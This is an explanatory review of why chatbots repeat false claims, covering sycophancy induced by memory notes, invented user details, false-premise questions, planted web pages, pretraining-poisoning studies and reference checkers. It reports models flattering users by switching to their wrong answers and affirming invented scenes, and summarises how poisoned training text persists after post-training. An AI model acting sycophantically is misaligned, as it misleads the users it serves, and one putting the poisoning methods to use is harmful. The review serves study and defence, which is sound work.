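They started with 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken view and an assistant replied. The team then put the original question to a model under five conditions. The model saw no earlier conversation, the full conversation, or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The measure was

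sycophancy rate = questions where the model switched to the user's wrong answer ÷ questions it had answered correctly without any earlier conversation

The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows:

| What the model saw before the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
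| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row is presumably above zero because the model's answers vary from run to run. For science and medicine, the notes raised the rate by only one to three percentage points over the full conversation. The large figures come from the moral dilemmas, where the user had defended a principle that would excuse the wrong action rather than misstated a fact. A model may reasonably give a user's values more weight than a mistaken belief about chemistry, although the dilemmas came from a collection that had excluded controversial principles.

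The notes did more harm than the conversation because they left things out. On the moral dilemmas, Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, totalling about 47 tokens. It recorded the user's opinion but mostly dropped the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was 43.7% when the simulated assistant supported the user's view and 42.1% when the assistant criticised that view. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user also accepted the criticism. So if the resident's chatbot tells her on Monday that the bridge is open, such a system may save only her belief that it is closed, unless she says that she was wrong.

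The label on the text also matters. Bensal and colleagues compared the notes and the full conversation under two kinds of prompt, one that introduced the text as memories and one that added almost nothing. These are the rates for the moral dilemmas:

| Text in the context | Minimal prompt | Introduced as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

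Replacing the conversation with notes raised the rate under both prompts, but so did leaving the conversation unchanged and calling it a memory. Perhaps a model treats a "memory" as already settled. With GPT-5.2, a summary that recorded who had said what cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, though it was about as long as the notes. Short notes therefore don't have to preserve the mistake and lose the correction.

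The conversations were synthetic, and the memory systems are products that developers add to their own chatbots, so the rates do not apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. Notes from the three systems could also help, correcting 38% to 43% of the model's wrong answers in science and medicine when the simulated user was right.

Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher failure rates. They gave 18 models sets of stored notes that included a user's belief, then asked neutral questions whose answers should not have depended on that belief. The median model failed on more than 97% of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. Failure rates fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes.

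Much of the contrast with the 3.5% in the first table comes from the method. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that misled models, so the benchmark consists of hard cases. They had a language model judge whether the notes had improperly influenced a written answer, which is easier to trigger than a switch to a wrong multiple-choice option. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers failed. If every answer had the same independent chance p of failing, the reported rate would be

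1 − (1 − p)³

and a reported rate of 59% would correspond to about 26% per answer. Real failures probably cluster on certain questions, so this is only a rough conversion.

When the team filtered the notes by relevance and added only those that closely matched the question, the average failure rate on stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But the failure rate on questions that required a stored detail rose from 20% to 97%. A false belief about the bridge is also highly relevant to a question about the bridge, so relevance alone is not enough to decide which notes to leave out.

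### Notes that the model made up

A chatbot can also seem to remember something nobody told it. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and asked them to do six personal tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked every claim about the user in the responses. It classed claims as unsupported if they were based on a stereotype or on nothing at all.

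Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were unsupported. If a user was a software engineer, went rock climbing and had a cat, for instance, a model might conclude that the user lived in a modern, minimalist apartment. A human annotator agreed with the judge in 95% of 400 sampled cases about whether a claim was unsupported.

The tasks encouraged some of this invention. Describing an unknown apartment requires making things up, and that task had the highest rate, 57.8%, compared with 27.0% for the gift task. A claim also counted as unsupported even if it matched the fictional user's full profile. The models could evidently keep to the evidence when the task required it. When the team instead asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts, with evidence, the judge found errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences.

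These guesses become false memories if a memory feature saves them. In a small pilot with two users, models updated a profile of each user over eight rounds of conversation. The average number of inferred details in GPT-5.5's profiles grew from 18.5 to 125, partly because the instructions required the models to preserve earlier entries. GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues propose that memory systems label each entry as stated or inferred. Without such labels, a model in a later session can't distinguish an earlier guess from something the user said.

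### Questions that supply the claim

The fourth explanation is that the model accepts a false claim in the user's question, which requires no stored note or false page. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this with films and books in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, calling their method a "hallucination audit under nudge trial". They chatted with a model about a film, then asked the question in their title. If the first answer did not confirm a scene, they insisted in a second message that there was an explicit reference to Hitler. In one example, GPT described such a scene in *Good Will Hunting*, which has none.

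They repeated this with 1,000 popular films. In a second experiment, each model wrote two false statements about every film and later judged whether they were true. The team then presented these false statements to the model as the user's favourite scenes.

| Model | Affirmed a Hitler reference at once | Affirmed it by the second message | Affirmed its own false scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | Very few |
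| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 64.6% |

Some films do mention Hitler, about 11.6% of them by the team's estimate. Even if GPT-5 recognised every one of these, it must have affirmed a nonexistent reference in about 39% of the other films:

(46.1 − 11.6) ÷ (100 − 11.6) ≈ 39%

By the same estimate, a model that affirmed only the real references would have scored about 11.6%. Claude scored lower, so it probably denied some references that exist.

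In most of the failures in the last column, the model had earlier judged the same statement false, so ignorance of the film cannot fully explain them. However, the team had no independent record of which statements were true, so in some cases the model's first judgement could have been wrong and its later agreement right. GPT-5 did much better in this experiment than with the Hitler question, perhaps because an invented plot event contradicts what a model has learned about the story, while a passing remark could occur in almost any film.

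The subject also made a difference. In a small test with 162 of the most-cited research papers, the models mostly resisted false statements. This is consistent with the lower rates of invented references on familiar topics, but it gives little reassurance about obscure papers. The models date from 2025, and newer versions may respond differently. Within the GPT and Gemini families, however, the oldest model tested was the least likely to affirm a Hitler reference.

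The false answers about these films arose without a planted source. But if a user had posted a false description of *Good Will Hunting* the week before, GPT's answer would have looked like proof that the description had reached the model.

### Telling the causes apart

The resident can identify the cause by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the claim disappears. She should ask about a detail that is hard to guess, such as the exact closure date given for the bridge on the false page. She also needs a control, a similar false claim that nobody has planted, such as the closure of another bridge in the town.

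| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Is the bridge open?" and not "Which road should I take while the bridge is closed?" | The claim disappears | The first question supplied it |
| Ask an equally leading question about the control claim | The model affirms it as often as the planted claim | The model goes along with such questions |
| Turn memory off or use a fresh account | The claim disappears | A stored note or past chat supplied it, directly or by changing the search |
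| Turn web search off | The claim disappears | The search found the false page |
| Turn memory and search off, and ask neutrally | The exact date still appears | The claim is in the weights |
| Repeat every condition | The rates hardly differ | The cause remains unknown |

If the claim disappears when the resident turns off either memory or search, the chatbot was probably using a stored note to find the page. She can check by asking again with search on and memory off, naming the bridge and town in full. If the claim returns, the chatbot can still find the page for anyone who asks precisely enough.

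Testing can itself plant the claim, because every ordinary chat about the bridge adds a past conversation that ChatGPT may draw on later. Temporary chats do not create memories, but they can still use existing ones. The user chooses whether a temporary chat is personalized before starting it and cannot change this afterwards. The resident can therefore compare personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats without adding to the memory she is testing. Unpersonalized chats also leave out custom instructions, so the comparison tests memory alone only if her instructions do not mention the bridge.

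If the chatbot mentions the bridge when the resident asks for a recipe, that detail probably didn't come from the question or a search. Pulipaka and colleagues call such unrelated mentions cross-domain leakage. In their hard cases, the median model leaked irrelevant personal details 53% of the time, and replacing the notes with those of other users cut the rates to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced such leakage by 8.8% on average by sorting the notes by subject without changing their content.

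One striking session is weak evidence because models so often agree with a leading question. By Bayes' theorem, a repeated claim multiplies the odds that memory supplied it by the ratio

P(model repeats the claim | memory supplied it) / P(model repeats the claim | nothing supplied it)

The top of this fraction can't exceed 1, so if the bottom is 39%, as estimated for GPT-5 on the film question, the ratio is at most about 2.6. Someone who thought memory and suggestion equally likely beforehand should then put the probability of memory at no more than 72%.

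A neutral question about a specific detail is much more informative. In a control test for *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how models use memories, four models answered 1,000 questions about a user without access to any earlier conversation, and each got fewer than 3% right. With 3% as the denominator, the ratio can reach 33, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to 97%. These rates come from other models and other questions, so the resident should use her own control claim to estimate the denominator.

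That estimate requires repeated runs in new sessions. If the false date appears in eight of ten personalized chats and one of ten unpersonalized ones, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a lead that large in fewer than one in 300 such comparisons. A lead of six to four would be inconclusive, because chance would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. Ten runs without the claim would also be inconclusive, because a claim that appears in a quarter of answers would be absent from all ten about 6% of the time. She should alternate the two kinds of chat on the same day, since the search results, the stored summary and the model may change between days.

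## Do planted claims fade, and what makes them persist?

If the owner of the false page about the bridge deletes it, the resident's chatbot may still tell her that the bridge is closed, because by then the claim may also be in a search company's copy of the page, a note from an earlier chat, a model's weights or a local newsletter. Deleting the page doesn't remove those copies, so how long the claim lasts depends on where else it has spread.

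| Where the claim is | What removes it | How long that takes | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page and search index | Deletion, a lower ranking, or better pages on the same question | Minutes for an edit, often days or weeks for the index | Copies on other sites, a ranking change, a question worded like the false page |
| Weights | Training on the truth, or a new model that never learned the claim | At least until the next version, often months | Old copies in the next training collection |
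| Stored memory | Deleting the note and the chat behind it | Moments once the user finds it, otherwise no limit | Another chat about the claim |
| Other people's documents | A correction or retraction that readers can see | Months or years, and often it never happens | Unmarked copies and later papers that cite them |

### Pages, rankings and debunkings

A search index keeps its copy of a deleted page until the crawler returns and finds the page gone, which may take hours for a busy news site and weeks for an obscure one. The search company can also remove a false page from the index or rank it lower, and a lower rank is often enough to keep it out of the model's answer. If the software gives the model only the top five results, a page that falls from fourth to sixth no longer affects the answer, even though it is still online.

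Debunking pages can push a false page down in the same way, as news coverage did with bixonimania, but only for some questions. "Is bixonimania real?" shares words with articles that call the disease fake, so those articles should rank well. "Which cream helps with bixonimania?" is closer to a page about symptoms and treatment, and the model may never search for evidence that the disease exists. It may not object to the premise either. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that a routine task can stop a model from correcting a false premise, even one it corrects when asked about it separately. A debunking is therefore more likely to reach people who already have doubts.

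The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own fact checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing the fact check, while others repeated the error. A fact check can evidently take effect within days, but it does not ensure that a chatbot will use it.

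Search companies can also act against a whole method of manipulation. In the 2000s, pranksters linked the words "miserable failure" to President Bush's biography from many websites, so Google's software associated the two. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to prevent such "Google bombs", but Fortune (2024) described the problem as returning with AI Overviews.

In May 2026 Google reworded its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers as well as its ordinary rankings, according to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice*. Offending sites can lose their ranking or disappear from the results, ForkLog reports. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. If so, the existing rules did not keep Germain's hot-dog ranking out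 of Google's answers.

PPC Land points out that Google has often announced a rule before it had software to enforce it at scale. Google's March 2026 spam update rolled out worldwide in 19.5 hours, but the company did not disclose what the update targeted. If a planted claim vanished that week, an outsider could not tell whether the update was responsible. The policy also covers only Google's own search products, so a page that Google demotes may still reach other companies' chatbots.

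### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A claim cannot fade from a released model while its weights stay fixed. It can weaken if the developer trains the model further, and it can disappear if the developer builds a new model from scratch using text that doesn't contain it. But an error can also turn up in one model after another, as a nonsense phrase from microbiology did.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, although scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two accidents. Digitised versions of two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 also used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning"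 differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. One version of GPT-3.5 rated the phrase 2.2 times as likely as the next candidate. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*, Witzenberger said this pattern dates the contamination to GPT-3. The team thinks the most likely source is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many companies use to train their models.

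The dating is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more rare text, so the difference in size could also explain the result, not only a change in training data. The test also used passages from the papers where the error began. It shows that a model can complete those passages wrongly, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would recommend the technique to a chemist.

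Chatbots also did not start the phrase's spread through journals, since the papers of 2017 and 2019 appeared before GPT-3. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes the phrase as a sign that investigators use to spot possible paper-mill products. One affected paper, published in 2022, matched a Telegram advertisement offering places on its author list. Some later writers may have copied the phrase from earlier papers without using a model.

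GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 come from different companies, so it is unlikely that both inherited the phrase from GPT-3's weights. Each probably learned it separately from overlapping web text. In that case, an error persists across models because its sources stay online, and retraining alone will not remove it.

The sources are hard to clean up. The Mozilla Foundation explains that Common Crawl deliberately curates little and leaves in even hate speech so that researchers can study it. Filtering is therefore up to each developer. A filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Outsiders can seldom check what a developer has removed, because most developers keep their training data secret.

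Publishers have corrected few of the papers. Springer Nature retracted one in 2024, two years after an anonymous chemist flagged it, and MDPI corrected another. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its papers as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### Whether a claim survives later training

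A planted claim must get through a developer's filters before it can affect the weights at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment on a web page would do so. They worked with saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, the software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters:

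0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of pages

This figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes a planted comment on every page with comments, although many sites restrict who may post. Still, it is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the open training collection Dolma 3. The filters are designed to catch low-quality text, not false statements. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training, but in the team's test about two thirds of the false claims remained after the rewriting.

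In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether claims planted in pretraining outlast the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. One token in a thousand came from invented conversations that favoured one product over another or stated a false comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas. After ordinary post-training on clean examples, the models still leaned towards the planted answers. Planted obedience to harmful requests did not persist after the same post-training.

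Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two prepared answers, so their test can detect a preference too weak to show up in conversation. They also used a large amount of poisoned text, 100 million tokens, and tried smaller amounts only for an attack that makes models produce gibberish.

Graf and colleagues planted false text at doses as low as one token in 100,000 and measured how much of the resulting shift in a model's preferences remained after post-training. About 40% remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. These experiments cannot establish whether the trend continues in commercial models, which are far larger. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of model size on planted beliefs.

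Post-training is brief compared with pretraining, so further pretraining on clean text might weaken a planted claim more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the study that made models produce gibberish with about 250 documents, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the planted response. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the false documents with clean text. Every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first, so a claim's initial strength is a poor guide to how long it will last.

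Ordinary facts fade unevenly too. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that forgetting follows a power law:

share retained after t steps ∝ t^(−a)

Here a is a positive number that sets how fast the model forgets. If half of what a model retained at step 100 is gone by step 1,000, half of the rest will be gone by step 10,000, so each further halving takes ten times as long as the one before. An earlier study, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), found that memory of a particular batch of text seemed to level off at a floor above zero. A slow power law and a floor are hard to tell apart within a single training run, and under either one a model may never completely lose what it has learned.

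Some experiments with finetuned models found much faster forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact after another. After twenty facts, it correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about the earlier ones, although varied training examples helped. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) defines a "memory half-life" as the number of later tasks after which average accuracy falls below half its starting value. With plain finetuning, the half-life was one or two tasks.

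Tian and Rizoiu found no such fading. They trained models on false capital cities, then trained them for 2,048 more steps on text that left out the countries involved. Afterwards, the models gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. The most likely reason for the difference is that the later text contained nothing about those capitals. In the other two studies, each new task was of the same kind as the old ones and could overwrite them. If so, training on unrelated clean text is a poor way to remove a planted claim. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of later training on the same claim.

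### What training on the truth repairs

Training on the true capitals worked much better, at least on direct questions. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. The planted claims may not have been deeply embedded in the first place. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, reversed up to 56.8% of the changes caused by misinformation just by intervening in a model's internal activity.

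But Tian and Rizoiu also tested the models with a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contains a country's capital. A fixed rule turns the answers into a choice among eight cities. Models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones and were then corrected chose the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance (12.5%). Models given the same correction but no false training scored 88.4%.

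The models chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so it had not come back. Instead, their yes-or-no answers had become nearly random. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, with accuracy at 82.7% after correction. The result for replaced facts also comes from only one model and three runs. In two other model families, the correction hurt models that had never seen a false capital, so some of the harm may come from repeated narrow training and not from the false statements.

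Models can retain a planted claim but lose its details, as the same researchers found with real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the posts said there had been arrests for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133.

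The exact number also became rarer as training went on. When Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged with lighting fires, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. But the replies were still far above 24, and when judged against thresholds of 50 and 100 charges, wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Searching the answers only for "183" would have made the misinformation seem to be fading. The posts account for only part of the error, since neutral training also ended with 68 wrong outcomes.

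### Notes in a memory feature

A saved note stays unchanged until the user deletes it or the software rewrites it. An automatically updated summary may drop an old detail, but a later chat about the bridge can put the claim back.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, its findings remain in downloaded copies, press reports and later papers that cite it. Training text may therefore contain a retracted finding many times and the retraction notice once or not at all. An invented reference persists in the same way once other authors have copied it.

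In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open-weight models that could not search the web. He gave each model the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had drawn wide attention in the press and on social media, and asked whether each paper had been retracted. All the retractions predated October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

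| Model | Retracted papers recognised | Retracted papers missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

The models had learned something about these retractions, because all three recognised the same 14 papers, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. But they often gave the wrong reason for the retractions they recognised. When they missed one, they often replied that the abstract did not mention a retraction, as if the question were only about the abstract.

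For comparison, Thelwall put the same question about thousands of papers that had not been retracted. With titles and abstracts, the models wrongly reported a retraction in 28 of about 48,800 answers. A "yes" is therefore a good reason to check a paper, but a "no" is worth very little. For GPT OSS, the best of the three, it multiplies the odds that a paper has been retracted by

P("no" | retracted) / P("no" | not retracted) ≈ 0.82 / 0.999 ≈ 0.82

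A reader who put the chance of a retraction at 10% should still put it at about 8% after getting a "no" from the model.

A mark on the paper itself worked better. Three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles were in the comparison set by accident, and when given the full text, the models detected the retraction in eight of nine cases. A chatbot that retrieves the journal's marked version therefore has a good chance of detecting the retraction, but an old copy on an author's website carries no such mark.

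Thelwall asked the models directly about retractions, which is the easiest test. A user who wants to know whether a treatment works will not usually think to ask about them. An earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues (2025) suggested that models without web access may never take retractions into account when answering such a question. Chatbots with search can look up a paper's status, but neither study measured how often the leading ones of late 2026 do so.

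### Telling fading from noise

A chatbot's answer can change because of chance, a new version of the product or a differently worded question, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the chatbot has forgotten or corrected a claim. Chance also affects training. Tian and Rizoiu trained three copies of their bushfire model that differed only in a random starting value, and the copies reported arson arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. Someone who tested the third copy in January and the second in June would see a drop from 8 to 2 that had nothing to do with time.

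NewsGuard's yearly comparison of chatbots shows the effect of product changes. The share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to web search and a greater willingness to answer. Excluding refusals, the false share rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling across all responses. Correct rebuttals also rose, from 51% to 65% of all responses. These changes could have happened without any particular falsehood growing stronger or weaker.

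The audit also averages results across three kinds of question. Dataconomy (2025) describes these as neutral questions, questions that assume the claim is true, and questions that try to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A debunking could easily improve the answers to neutral questions but not the others, so a test of fading should report results for each kind of question separately.

It also needs a control claim, as the resident's test for memory did. The share of the planted effect that remains is then

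(planted rate now − control rate now) ÷ (planted rate at the start − control rate at the start)

Suppose a chatbot repeats the planted claim in 60% of answers and affirms the control claim in 10%, and six months later the figures are 35% and 10%. The gap has fallen from 50 percentage points to 25, so the remaining share is one half and the claim's half-life would be six months.

Such an estimate needs many answers. With 20 answers for each date, a fall from 12 that repeat the claim to 7 would happen by chance about one time in ten. With 100 answers for each date, a fall from 60 to 35 would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The answers should be collected over several days, because 100 answers given in one afternoon may all depend on the same search results.

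The tester should record the model version and the retrieved pages each time, keep memory off, and ask every question both with and without search. If the claim disappears only from the answers with search, the index or the ranking has probably changed and the claim is still in the weights. If it disappears from the answers without search on the day a new version comes out, the developer has replaced the weights. The tester can also save a copy of an open-weight model at the start and use it as a check, since any change in its answers to identical text must come from chance. The tester should also ask for the story and for decisions that depend on it, because the bushfire models had nearly stopped giving the planted number while their estimates were still far too high.

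## Which checks catch false sources, and what does each miss?

Before relying on a chatbot's answer, a reader can use five checks that are quicker than waiting six months to see whether a claim fades. They test whether (1) the cited work exists, (2) the model gives the same details when asked again, (3) the source supports the claim, (4) the sources are independent and credible, and (5) the system declines to answer when its evidence is weak. An invented reference usually fails the first check, but a planted page can pass the first three.

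### Does the work exist?

A reference checker is a program that splits a reference into fields such as title, authors and year, then looks for the closest record in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed and arXiv. It needs a rule for how close a match must be. Naser's program used

title similarity = different words found in both titles ÷ different words found in either title

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

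The strict rule would count the Cabanac reference in the dental paper as hallucinated because it leaves out the subtitle, even though the preprint is real. The preprint's full title has 16 different words, and seven of them are in the subtitle, so the similarity is 9/16. With the right authors and year, the reference scores about 74, below the 80 that Naser required for a confirmed match. The reference's journal and DOI were wrong, but they don't affect the score.

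In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found that 33 were invented or had wrong details.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
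| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. The sample was only three documents. HalRef did poorly, possibly because it is designed for papers in the format of one conference series. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction of references from PDF files, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

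False alarms matter because nearly all references in a real manuscript are good. If r is the share of bad references, d the share of those that a checker catches, and f the share of good references that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r))

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured d and f on a benchmark of real, altered and invented references. The last two columns below apply the formula with r at 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, and at 0.39%, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv in 2025.

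| Checker | Bad caught (d) | Good flagged (f) | Flags right if r = 2% | Flags right if r = 0.39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no search | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 0.8% |
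| Rule-based program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 9% |

The two values of r are not directly comparable, because the benchmark also counts real works with wrong details as hallucinations. At either value, most flags from every checker would be false alarms. The bottom row probably overstates how well the rule-based program works, because the team developed it alongside the benchmark and treats the result as an upper limit. The rates are also unstable, with Claude Opus 4.7 flagging 7.2% of the good references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

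Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 84% to 97%, but also its false alarm rate from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are routinely missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it, and leaving unclear cases to a person. The *Lancet* audit followed a similar rule and had a precision of 91%.

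Database checks can flag real works as false, because some are missing from every database. A web search found 8 of 75 references that Naser's program had classed as hallucinated. In Naboulsi's study, database lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because they could not tell a nonexistent work from one outside the databases. Accepting every database match without review also proved unreliable, because it let some false references through. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that most suspicious references in computing education had mismatched details, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. Manual checks confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers.

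Web links need a different test, because a dead link may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate dead links from invented ones. An archived copy proves that a page existed, but a page with no archived copy may also have existed, since no archive is complete.

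Existence checks have the most trouble with small changes to real references. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the hardest cases for almost every model were real titles with a word or two changed and author lists swapped between papers. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references that combine a real conference with a title it never published, or surnames from the right field that never appeared together on a paper. Each part looks right by itself, so a checker has to look up the combination.

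A checker that does well on clean test data can still flag many good references. In the tests for *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 good references taken from clean database records, but it flagged 48% of 2,889 good references collected from manuscripts and other scholarly sources. *CiteAudit*'s own system flagged 5% of the second set and caught 95% of the bad references, but the same team built the system and the benchmark, which gave it an advantage. *CiteAudit* also reports that chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, so a user who asks a chatbot whether a reference is real may get an answer from the model's weights.

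Human checking isn't reliable either. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 86.7% of researchers reported verifying references, but 41.5% admitted to risky practices such as copying reference entries without checking them.

### Does the model give the same details again?

A model can help expose its own invented references because their details often change from one answer to the next. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed an idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask open questions. They had models list titles on 200 computer-science topics, then asked a direct question about each title, whether the work existed, and an indirect one, who wrote it. They asked the indirect question three times in separate sessions. The model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the average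 was the consistency score.

One check compares a model's answers about who wrote a work. For the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one answer named four authors and another named three, with no name in common, so the pair scores zero. The models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented works and often recalled who wrote real ones. The check needs no database, so it can help with works that databases lack, provided the model learned about them in training.

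Users can also filter a whole list by keeping the references that recur across runs or models, which are much more likely to be real. But agreement between closely related models is weaker evidence. Naser found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models.

Newer detectors group answers by meaning and measure how widely they are spread. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

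H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Ten answers with different meanings give an entropy H of ln 10, or about 2.3. Ten answers with the same meaning give H = 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the test misses a false answer that the model repeats consistently.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats, using trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

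A second model can help catch self-consistent errors, in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe that uses another model's internal activity, and it improved detection of these errors in every test.

Planted claims are harder to catch, because several developers may train on the same false text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both completed passages with "vegetative electron microscopy", so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. If the false claim comes from retrieval, repeating the question mostly checks whether the search keeps returning the same page.

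### Does the source support the claim?

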